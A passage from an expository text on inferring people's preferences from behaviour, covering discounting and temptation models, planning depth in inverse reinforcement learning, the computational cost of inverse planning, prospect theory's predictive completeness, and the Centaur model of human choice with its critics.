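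The textbook gives equal probability to five discount rates, including zero, so with eight rewards there are 40 equally likely pairs. Leaving noise aside, the pairs that fit Alice's behaviour are these:

| k | Values of R for which she waits eight days | Values for which she then works on the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.5, 2 | none |
| 2 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
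| 4 | all eight | 6, 7, 8 |

Sixteen pairs fit eight days of waiting, and R is below the cost of the work in only five of them, so the model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. She works on the last day in four of the sixteen, or 25%, which is close to the probability of about 20% that the textbook reports with noise included. Once she has worked, only those four pairs remain, and their average R is 6.25, up from 4.4 at the start. The observer ends up thinking that Alice cares more about the task than they first supposed.

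After six days, an assistant using the rational model would have had good grounds, by its own calculations, to drop the paper from Alice's to-do list. One using the discounting model would have had reason to send a reminder or ask her, though it could not have drawn a firm conclusion before the ninth day. Only one of the eight possible rewards fits her waiting when k is fixed at zero, but all eight fit when k can take any of five values. Allowing for a bias protects the observer from false certainty, but it also means the observer learns less from the same behaviour.

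Discounting is only one explanation of delay. In *Procrastination as temporal decision making*, Chebolu and Dayan set out to model several mechanisms, and ask, among other things, why people deliberately put off tasks they may fail at. If Alice delayed because she feared the paper would be bad, an observer who attributes her delay to impatience could get both k and R wrong.

### A rival account of temptation

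Psychologists disagree about what temptation is, and the choice of theory affects what an observer concludes. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains it by two systems in the mind, each with its own rewards. System 1 is fast and impulsive, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. For someone on a diet, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. System 2 makes the decision, but overriding system 1 takes effort:

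value of an option = r₂(option) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(option))

The subscripts refer to the two systems, and ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut has a value of −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the person eats kale now only if ψ is at most 2. If they are ordering today for tomorrow, system 1 discounts its loss more steeply than system 2 discounts its gain, so they order kale at higher values of ψ, up to 3.3 with the discount factors that Peysakhovich uses in a later simulation. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow, the same reversal that hyperbolic discounting produces.

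The two theories can lead to different conclusions about what the person wants. In the earlier example, a donut was worth 4 to Alice, so an assistant that had learned this would offer her one if the alternative was nothing. On Peysakhovich's account, if system 2's rewards are taken as the true ones, the dieter would be better off with nothing. Peysakhovich considers it an advantage that the two-system theory can be used to determine whether an intervention helps, whereas with hyperbolic discounting someone has to decide which day's preferences count. But the two-system theory provides this answer only because the modeller has made the normative assumption that system 2's rewards represent what the person wants.

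Peysakhovich then simulated two-system dieters on a grid and applied IRL to their paths. Even with 50 paths from every possible starting point and the correct discount rates, rational IRL inferred that the dieters liked donuts, because they ate one whenever they started close to it. The two-system models inferred the correct preferences when they matched the simulated dieters exactly. The two versions of the model differ in whether system 1's estimates account for future self-control. When dieters simulated with one version were fitted with the other, the inferred order of preferences was correct in one of the two mismatched cases, but the other produced the same kind of error as the rational model. A model of the right general type can therefore still infer the wrong preferences, even with plenty of data.

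### How far ahead people plan

People also differ from ideal planners in how far they look ahead, and this too can distort the inferred reward. In the textbook's example, someone repeatedly chooses between a machine that always gives chocolate and one that gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. They think there is a 30% chance that the second machine gives champagne every time, value champagne at 20, and choose chocolate.

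If the person has ten choices and plans all ten, sticking with chocolate suggests that they love it. Trying the other machine once would lose them at most one chocolate, and might get them champagne every time. Sticking with chocolate makes sense only if it is worth more than about 16. If they look just one choice ahead, it makes sense as long as chocolate is worth more than 6. An observer who assumes full planning could therefore considerably overestimate the value of chocolate, and the error grows with the number of choices remaining.

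One solution is to infer how much planning each person does. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) estimated a "budget" of computation from people's behaviour. Its models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes and meaning from utterances, and at predicting chess moves. The budgets correlated with players' skill.

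*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth of planning vary from moment to moment. It builds on *adversarial IRL*, which trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to distinguish a participant's moves from those of an artificial player, and this comparison yields a reward function. The other controls the artificial player and learns to collect that reward. Standard adversarial IRL assumes the player adds up rewards over the whole future.

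Their method, SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial IRL), replaces this with three assumptions about each participant: a single reward function guides them in every situation; they add up rewards explicitly for only a limited number of steps and use a learned estimate for everything after that; and this number of steps, or depth, depends on the situation. Because the depths aren't observed, SC-AIRL trains a separate policy for each of four possible depths, all with the same reward. It then fits a "router", a network that estimates how much weight each depth should have in each situation.

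Kim and colleagues tried this on two computer tasks. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The researchers measured *top-1 accuracy*, the proportion of moments at which the participant took the action the model predicted as most likely, on maps and traffic scenarios kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 0.549 with standard adversarial IRL to 0.647 with their method on the road-crossing task, and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway task.

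Only part of the improvement came from letting depth change with the situation. A version that used the same policies but fixed the weights for each episode scored 0.617 and 0.675. Plain imitation, which copies participants' actions without inferring any reward, did better than all of these, with 0.689 and 0.794. However, a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would score about the same as imitation's 0.794 on driving, because the drivers did nothing at 79.4% of the test moments.

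SC-AIRL makes some progress in separating what people want from how they pursue it, which imitation cannot do. In the crossing task, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined. In six of them, participants stood still more often than they moved forward, presumably because a car was coming. The method thus treats waiting as a means of getting across, whereas a summary of behaviour would only record that people often wait.

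The inferred rewards hardly depended on the new assumptions about planning. SC-AIRL's reward correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly below the correlation between two runs of SC-AIRL on the same data (about 0.80 and 0.87). The improvement in prediction therefore seems to have come mainly from a better *planner*, the part of the model that turns a reward into actions. In the procrastination example, by contrast, changing the planner reversed the conclusion about what Alice wanted.

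Both methods learned from the same episodes with closely related techniques and could share an error, so their agreement does not establish that they found what the participants really wanted. During training, SC-AIRL also adds rewards that the researchers chose, such as a penalty for collisions, so it partly assumes how much people mind crashing. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the true one or apply it to environments that work differently. The regret test has still not been done, so no one has shown that a machine acting on these rewards would serve the participants well.

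Drivers' self-reports give the inferred planning depths some outside support. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive changed their planning depth more when a car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores. But this measure of depth varied considerably between training runs, and the correlation is evidence for the planner, not the reward.

### Adding biases one at a time

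Each of these models corrects for an error that its designers already knew about. Hyperbolic discounting helps explain the procrastinator's behavior, but not that of the student in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take, a common tendency called the *planning fallacy*. A model with random noise doesn't distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier but underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later but overestimated it. Designers who know about the planning fallacy can build it into their model, as others have done with limited attention.

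There is no agreed list of biases, and it is not clear what would belong on one. The textbook does not assume a firm scientific distinction between biases and the limits of memory and time, because many apparent biases may be efficient shortcuts. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the word covers several different kinds of thing. Limited reasoning changes how a person predicts consequences, weakness of will changes how much weight they give to short-term wants, and priming, if it works, changes what they notice. A program with a parameter for one of these may be unable to represent the others.

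Prejudice is harder still, because it has the same form as a preference. Someone who avoids a certain group of people may wish they didn't, or may endorse doing so. A designer can give prejudice its own parameter, but the model may fit the person's choices equally well whether it counts the avoidance as a bias or as something the person wants.

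## How much computation does a psychological model demand?

Every bias in a psychological model adds a quantity for the learner to infer, and checking each guess about it takes a lot of computation. To judge how well a combination of wants and biases explains someone's actions, the learner has to work out what a person with that combination would have done, which means solving that person's planning problem. The learner therefore has to run a planning calculation inside its search, once for each combination it considers.

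### Counting the operations

Suppose someone can walk around a ten-by-ten grid of street corners for up to 50 steps, with four possible moves at each corner. The standard method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it goes through all 100 corners and, for each of the four moves, averages over all 100 corners where the person might end up. Rawat and Rust give the number of operations per step as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which here is 40,000. Fifty steps take 2 million operations.

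If the grid has three shops, and each could be worth any of ten amounts to the person, the learner has 1,000 reward functions to check. That takes 2 billion operations, or two seconds at a billion per second. If the learner also considers five rates of hyperbolic discounting, five levels of noise, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated about temptation, it has 50,000 combinations to check. Each combination also takes longer, because a hyperbolic discounter values the same corner differently depending on how far ahead they are looking. The learner therefore needs a sweep for every pairing of a step with a delay, or 1,275 sweeps instead of 50. The total is about 2.5 trillion operations, or a little over 40 minutes. Doubling the number of steps would double the work for a rational planner and roughly quadruple it for a hyperbolic one.

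Each move leads to only one or two corners, so a more efficient program could skip most of the averaging and run much faster. The number of states is a harder problem. If the grid has ten doors, each open or shut, each corner becomes 1,024 states. A sweep then takes about a thousand times longer for the efficient program and a million times longer for the standard one. Continuous quantities, such as income, cause the same kind of growth, since dividing d of them into N levels each gives N^d states. Rawat and Rust explain that random sampling and neural networks may keep computation from growing this fast for some kinds of problem, but Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that no algorithm can do so in the worst case.

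Incomplete knowledge adds states. Someone who doesn't know which doors are open has a *partially observed* problem, and the usual solution is to include the person's beliefs in the state. If one look settles whether a door is open, each door has three possibilities (unseen, seen open and seen shut), and ten doors give 59,049 combinations for every corner. If people learn gradually, for example by finding out which shops they like, each belief is a probability that can take any value between 0 and 1. The learner also has to repeat the calculation for every set of beliefs the person might have started with.

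### Many goals at once

Blokpoel (2010) asked in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* whether inverse planning could work outside simple experiments. The models Baker and colleagues fitted to their films of moving dots remain feasible as they grow because each dot has only one goal at a time, or one goal and a current subgoal. But people often want several things at once. In Blokpoel's example, a boy whose stomach is rumbling searches the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. His mother infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet.

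With several goals, finding the most probable combination is *NP-hard*. A fast method that always worked would also solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses a logic puzzle that asks whether a set of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", can all hold together. Blokpoel lets each letter stand for a goal that the person may or may not have, and each condition for an action that the person takes only if the condition holds. Anyone who could always find goals that explain all the actions could therefore solve the puzzle.

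The problem is still hard even if the observer sees only one action, if they see a great many, or if every goal is a yes or no. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises conditions that do help, based on a fuller analysis in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013). Inference is feasible if each goal has few possible values and either the person has few goals at once or one explanation is close to certain.

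Zeppi and Blokpoel illustrate the gap between feasible and infeasible computation with a problem of size 50. Their imagined computer takes 25 milliseconds if the time needed grows with the square of the size, but about 357 years if the time doubles with every unit of size. Settling for an approximate answer does not generally help, since Blokpoel notes that approximating the most probable explanation is also intractable.

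These results understate the difficulty of preference inference because they take the probability of each action, given the person's goals, as part of the input, which leaves out the computation needed for planning. But they also overstate the difficulty by considering the worst case, in which goals can combine in any way. IRL researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and scenery. If the person is also a Boltzmann-style noisy optimiser, a learner can improve the weights a little at a time and be sure of approaching the best fit, without trying every combination. That guarantee does not automatically extend to models with biases.

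### Planning in short bursts

One way to reduce the computation is to assume that people don't plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who thinks ahead until they have examined a limited number of possible situations, 38 on average. The person then heads for a promising one and plans again when they get there or when something unexpected happens.

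The observer keeps ten hypotheses for each possible goal, each combining that goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted those actions, and extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it. This saves the observer from working out what the person would do in situations that never arise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian IRL, which computes a full policy for every goal in advance. The tasks were driving a taxi, collecting gems in a maze with locked doors, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. The table shows the average time per observed step and how often each method ranked the true goal first when the person was three quarters of the way through a task.

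| Task | States | Goals | Time, short bursts | Time, full planning | Correct, short bursts | Correct, full planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 2.55 s | 0.16 s | 67% | 92% |
| Maze | about 100,000 | 3 | 0.86 s | 154 s | 74% | 33% |
| Blocks | about 100,000 | 5 | 4.15 s | 63.6 s | 91% | 56% |
| Servers | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 28 s | 1,069 s | 87% | 5% |

Full planning was faster and more accurate than the short-burst method on the tiny taxi task. On the maze and server tasks, it did no better than guessing because it reached its limit of 250,000 updates without finding usable plans. The times are only a rough guide because the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, but the short-burst method also examined far fewer states (about 2,100 in the maze).

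Much of the short-burst method's advantage came from concentrating its planning on relevant states. When the researchers concentrated full planning on the states that appeared in the test data, which no real observer could know in advance, it was right 80% of the time in the maze and always right on the servers. How the method models people matters more when they fail. In one maze, the person uses their only key on the first of two doors that guard a blue gem, and then gets stuck. The short-burst method correctly infers that they wanted the blue gem, while Bayesian IRL favours a red one and stops learning once no gem is within reach. In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the short-burst method's inferences and 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even when the test data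 guided its planning.

The observer also has to assume roughly the right amount of planning effort. When simulated people examined only about 8 situations at a time and the observer still assumed 38, accuracy in the maze fell from 73% to 53%, partly because people who plan so little behave more randomly. On routes taken by five real people, the method was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

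People can also carry out a sensible plan for the wrong goal, like a traveller who hurries to catch the 9:15 when their ticket is for the 9:50. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) covers mistaken goals, plans and actions, and points out that most models of how people infer goals allow only for random slips in action. An observer who allows for more kinds of mistake has more hypotheses to track.

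### Shortcuts from economics

Economists have dealt with the same nested calculation since the 1980s in *dynamic discrete choice* models. These describe people who repeatedly choose between separate options, such as keeping a car or replacing it, when each choice affects later ones. The original method solves the person's planning problem again for every reward function it tries.

In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid most of this work. The learner usually has records of what people did in each state, so it can use them instead of calculating what people will do next. Rawat and Rust set out the steps for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The learner first estimates how often people choose each action in each state. It then calculates how much of each feature someone who behaves this way can expect to collect after each action, and adds a correction for the unseen reasons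 behind people's choices. The expected features stay the same when the weights change, so the learner can test new weights with a simple multiplication.

In the grid with three shops, this means solving four sets of 100 equations once. Each set takes roughly a million operations, so the total is about 4 million, compared with 2 billion for checking every reward function separately. However, the estimates are noisy where there are few records. Later methods reduce this problem by using the inferred reward to improve the estimated choice probabilities, then inferring the reward again. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner calculation in a different way, is up to a thousand times faster, and allows the reward function to be a neural network.

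Hotz and Miller's shortcut assumes that people correctly predict their own behaviour. Every day, the procrastinator in the previous section expected to do the work the next day, but she kept putting it off. If the learner uses the record of what she did in place of what she expected, it leaves out the mistake that explains her delay. These models also commonly assume that people's beliefs about the world are correct, which rules out someone walking to a café that they wrongly think is open. Economists can relax both assumptions, but they then have to specify what people expect instead of simply reading it from the data.

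### Choosing what to notice

A model of attention can include a bias and still reuse most of its planning. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who keep only part of the scene in mind. Before setting off, the driver chooses a simplified picture C, which is a set of objects to take into account. They then drive as well as possible on the assumption that nothing else is there. The probability of choosing each picture is:

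P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + λ_ice × ice(C) + λ_cone × cones(C) + λ_car × cars(C))

V(C) is the average reward the driver would actually get by planning with this picture. |C| is the number of objects in it, which stands for the mental effort of keeping track of them. The last three terms count the ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars in the picture. Each λ represents a habit of attention, with a positive value making the driver more likely to notice that kind of object and a negative value making them more likely to ignore it. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative λ for ice.

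The learner observes the driving but not the picture, so for each possible picture it calculates the probability of the observed driving, multiplies this by P(C), and adds up the results. It then searches for the values of λ that maximize the total. Ten objects give 1,024 possible pictures, each with its own planning problem. But the best way to drive with a given picture doesn't depend on λ, so the learner can solve these problems once and reuse the answers for every combination of habits.

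Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car and lost 10 for hitting a cone. Ice had no penalty but could make the car slide into something else. Each λ was between −50 and 50, and the learner was given 125 trips by each driver. It recovered the habits for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars, even though ignoring a parked car can end the trip.

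Suppose noticing a parked car improves the expected score by 61 points. Even a driver with a λ of −50 would notice it, because 61 − 1 − 50 is above zero. Every other driver in the simulation would notice it too, so the learner could not tell them apart. Hitting a cone loses only 10 points, so a much weaker habit of ignoring cones is enough to change how someone drives.

This result assumes that the model's drivers choose what to notice according to how much it would help them, as if they already knew which objects were dangerous. Real drivers sometimes crash because they overlooked something important. A model that makes such lapses very unlikely may be a poor guide to how well a learner could detect them.

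Ordinary IRL could not explain the simulated driving as a preference for ice. In one test, the researchers gave it the true reward function and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, the amount of noise and how much the driver discounted the future. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

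The researchers then used ten real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, in which the driver had to do things like merge or give way. Here they replaced planning with a neural network that had already learned to drive in a simulator. To see how someone who had noticed only one van would drive, they hid every other vehicle from the network and let it drive. Training such a network takes up to a day on one graphics processor. Testing 166 pictures, with 40 runs each, took an hour. After that, a laptop took about three and a half minutes to infer one driver's habits from 12 minutes of driving.

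The method reliably recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers, but the researchers had simplified the problem. Each picture contained exactly one other vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 possible pictures instead of 32,768. The driver kept the same picture throughout a trip, and the researchers told the learner in advance which three habits to look for. The scenes were real, but the driving was simulated with the same model that the learner used to infer the habits.

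The learner was also given the reward function, and the network had learned to drive for that one only. This seriously limits the method for inferring preferences. To infer what drivers want as well as what they notice, the learner would need a network for each reward function it considers, or one that can adapt to many. Otherwise it would have to solve a new planning problem for each reward function.

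### What a learner can handle now

Learners can model several biases in small grids, handle puzzles with up to about 20 possible goals, and infer the attention habits of simulated drivers whose rewards are known. They can use far more data if they treat people as noisy optimisers, as the Google Maps model did with 110 million trips. Inferring rewards and mental limits together is harder, but SC-AIRL inferred both rewards and planning depth in two simple traffic tasks with human players. None of these systems combines the scale of Google Maps with a detailed account of false beliefs, temptation and attention.

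People still supply most of the description of a task, so more computing power will not solve the whole problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote out the rules of each task and the possible goals, and economists usually choose the features that a reward can depend on. Language models can take over some of this work. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) starts from a description in ordinary language and uses a formal version of the scene to calculate the probability of each goal. However, it returns to the Boltzmann rule, which allows for random errors but not systematic ones.

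The list of goals is the hardest part to supply. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that most models of goal inference start from a small, fixed set of goals, so they don't explain how people think of plausible goals. It suggests candidates based on the subgoals that the observer has already seen someone pursue. Without something like this, a learner can be confidently wrong however fast it runs. If its list contains only hunger and a taste for sweet things, it will divide all the probability between those two, even if the boy in the kitchen was looking for a candy bar to give to his mother.

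## How well do psychological models predict choices?

Fast inference is of little use if the choice model is inaccurate. The usual check on accuracy is the prediction test. Psychologists and economists have run it many times with gambles, because a gamble takes one line to describe and the researcher knows exactly what the person was offered.

### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory replaces the probability p with a weight w(p). A gamble that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, has this value:

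value = w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

w(p) = δ × p^γ ÷ (δ × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The function v turns money into value. It is z^α for gains and has a separate exponent for losses. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get relatively more weight and large ones get less. A δ below 1 lowers the weight on the first outcome at every probability.

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) fitted this model to the answers of 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the sure amount they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. The best fit had α = 1.024, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. With these values, a 10% chance of winning 100 has a weight of 13.6% and v(100) is 112, so the gamble has a value of about 15. The paper uses this value as the predicted sure amount, which is reasonable when α is so close to 1. The model thus predicts that people will ask for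 15 in place of a gamble that pays 10 on average. For a 90% chance of 100, the weight is only 61% and the prediction is 68.

Expected utility theory cannot explain both answers with one attitude to risk. If v(z) = z^α and people use the true probabilities, the first answer requires α = 1.22 (risk-seeking) and the second α = 0.28 (strongly risk-averse).

### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

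Prospect theory's average squared error on the students' answers was 67.4, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 8. That looks poor, but students gave different answers to the same gamble, so no model that knows only the gamble could get them all right. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a theory's *completeness*:

completeness = (error of a crude guess − error of the theory) ÷ (error of a crude guess − lowest achievable error)

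For gambles, the crude guess is the average payout. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts each answer from the average answer to the same gamble in the rest of the data. They did the same for two other kinds of behaviour. In one, people played simple games for the first time, each choosing one of three moves without knowing the opponent's. In the other, people tried to imitate eight flips of a fair coin, and the theories had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

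| Behaviour | Theory | Error, crude guess | Error, theory | Error, lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing gambles | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games in which no move is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly better move | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
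| Imitating a coin | Best of two theories | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the rest. In all of these games, its prediction was the best reply to random play. This rule predicted choices almost as well as the lookup table when one move did much better than the others against random play.

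People do alternate too much between heads and tails, as the coin theories assume. But a table based only on the number of heads so far reached 59% completeness, so the theories missed a lot that was easy to find.

Prospect theory's score of 95% is impressive, but it applies to an average person. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lookup table's error fell to 55.5. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.1. It was again nearly complete, but against a stricter benchmark, because the table now contained some information about who was answering. Learning one particular person's preferences requires a model that also captures differences within those groups.

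Prospect theory may also owe some of its score to flexibility. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a test in which researchers fitted the theory to randomly generated behaviour. On a scale where 0 means a theory can fit anything and 1 means it fits no better than a crude baseline, prospect theory scored 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes. A good fit to such gambles is therefore weak evidence that people weigh probabilities as the theory describes. Gambles with more outcomes are a harder test, because the theory rules out more of the possible answers. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter form of completeness that averages over all of a theory's parameter settings, including those that fit badly, so that flexibility raises a theory's score less.

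### Thousands of gambles and an open competition

Small sets of gambles can make a theory look more accurate than it is, since researchers often choose gambles to illustrate a known effect. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on choices in about 13,000 problems. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), the network captured regularities that were absent from all 21 existing theories. It learned prospect theory's S-shaped curve for the value of gains and losses from the choices, but it also showed that the value people gave an outcome depended on the context in ways that no theory had described.

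Peterson and colleagues also kept the form of each theory but let a network learn its curves. Liang reports that prospect theory with learned curves predicted slightly better than expected utility with a learned curve, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas for w. So some of prospect theory's error came from formulas that researchers had picked for convenience.

Studies disagree about which psychological theory predicts choices best. *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models in which a variant of prospect theory best predicted the choices of individuals, but a very different model, BEAST, did best in two open competitions. BEAST assumes that people are sensitive mainly to the average payout and to the chance of regretting their choice. Suppose someone can choose between 3 for sure and a 10% chance of 32. Prospect theory, with the Zurich weights,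 favours the gamble because it overweights the small probability, whereas a wish to avoid regret favours the sure 3 because it turns out better nine times in ten.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on the second competition, which used 270 choice problems, including 14 classic demonstrations of odd behaviour. In some problems people did not know the probabilities, and in most they chose repeatedly and learned the outcome of each choice. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems and then had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones, which the organisers kept secret until the deadline.

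The organisers scored each of the twenty entries by the number of people one would have to observe in a new problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored about 24. It used *gradient boosting*, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and it took BEAST's predictions as one of its inputs. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no psychological theory came sixteenth, with 15.2.

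Another comparison of the theories used 48 problems with known probabilities and only the choices people made before they saw any outcomes. Prospect theory was designed for these conditions, yet it scored 7.2 and BEAST scored 15.2. Without a term for noise, prospect theory scored 1.0, so its predictions were about as useful as watching one other person choose. Much of a choice model's accuracy can depend on the part that describes how consistently people choose.

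A method without theory was bound to struggle with only 210 problems to learn from. A later version of the work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), tests the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, on two much larger datasets. BEAST-GB predicted choices better than dozens of psychological models and better than neural networks with extensive training data. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been trained on, and did better there than simply carrying over people's behaviour from another setting. Theory thus remained useful even when data were plentiful, although BEAST alone sometimes did badly.

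### Centaur

All these models deal with one kind of task. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, point out that prospect theory doesn't explain how people learn, plan or explore. They built Centaur to predict choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and wrote out each person's whole session as text. They then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained them to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the session, including the instructions, what the person saw and their earlier choices.

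Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in its training better than the specialised psychological models developed for each experiment. Binz and colleagues then tested it on tasks that differed more from its training data. One was the *two-step task*, in which people make two choices in a row in search of a reward, and which researchers use to separate habit from planning. Centaur was trained on a version with a story about spaceships and tested on one about magic carpets. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the specialised model and 53% for Llama. (These figures are geometric means, converted from the logarithmic scores that researchers use.) Another task had three options, while Centaur had trained only on versions with two options or more than three. The figures there were 66% for Centaur, 54% for Llama and 38% for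 the specialised model, which was only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

Accuracy was much lower on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

### What the critics found

Some critics suspected that Centaur's predictions relied largely on patterns in the order of people's choices and little on the task itself. Oh and Gobet describe two studies from 2025, each covering four experiments, in which Centaur kept much of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the person's earlier choices. Their own, broader test covered 27 experiments and used eight smaller models of the same kind. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. But they did worse than guessing when Oh and Gobet replaced the details of what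 people had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and worse still when only the earlier choices were left.

This is good evidence that such models use the content of the task when they have it, but weaker evidence about how much of human behaviour depends on that content. The models had never trained on vague prompts, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar text. A model trained on earlier choices alone might do better.

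Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether the special training was needed. They gave other language models a description of how the two-step task works, without training them on it, and found that these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. They warn against concluding that a system works the way people do just because it gives the same answers.

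Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur rules out nothing comparable, and that the same method could learn to reproduce almost any regular behaviour, human or otherwise. Binz and colleagues checked whether the finished model is specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of those made by an artificial player with matched statistics. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the method would have learned the behaviour of a different species just as readily.

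Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, whereas many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly. Nobody had tested whether people given the written versions would behave the same way.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in their 2024 preprint as the first true unified model of human cognition. Orr and colleagues note that they make a much weaker claim in the published paper. The prediction results do not depend on whether Centaur is a unified model of cognition.

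### Small models and new experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Model size made little difference on the experiments in the collection. Eight of the models, with 600 million to 14 billion parameters, gave the choices of new participants a typical probability of 58% to 60%, as did their reproduction of the full-sized Centaur. Adding more data of the same kind brought smaller and smaller gains. The models seem close to a limit, beyond which people's choices in these experiments may be unpredictable from the text.

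The same eight models ranged from 36% to 45% on eighteen experiments from outside the collection, and larger models did clearly better. A small model is therefore good enough for predicting how new people will choose in a familiar task, but size helps when the task is new. Training on people's choices also helped less on new experiments. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, a 14-billion-parameter model, on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones.

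*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results in a distant field. It used nine published studies in which programmers did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would print or rating how readable it was. Centaur matched the programmers' answers better than Llama did. It also gained more from information about the task and relied less on earlier answers, the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned only shortcuts. The paper compared Centaur only with Llama, so it doesn't show how Centaur would compare with a good psychological theory of how people read code.

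### From one session to a lifetime

The parameters of a fitted model are often used to describe the person, but they can be much less certain than the model's predictions. Suppose Carl values every unit of money equally but is pessimistic about his chances (α = 1, δ = 0.5, γ = 0.525). Dana is less pessimistic but values each additional unit less than the last (α = 0.63, δ = 1, γ = 0.42). Both would accept about 14 in place of a 10% chance of 100, and about 33 in place of an even chance. In place of a 90% chance, Carl would accept 61 and Dana 59, so a slightly different answer to that one question could make Carl look like Dana.

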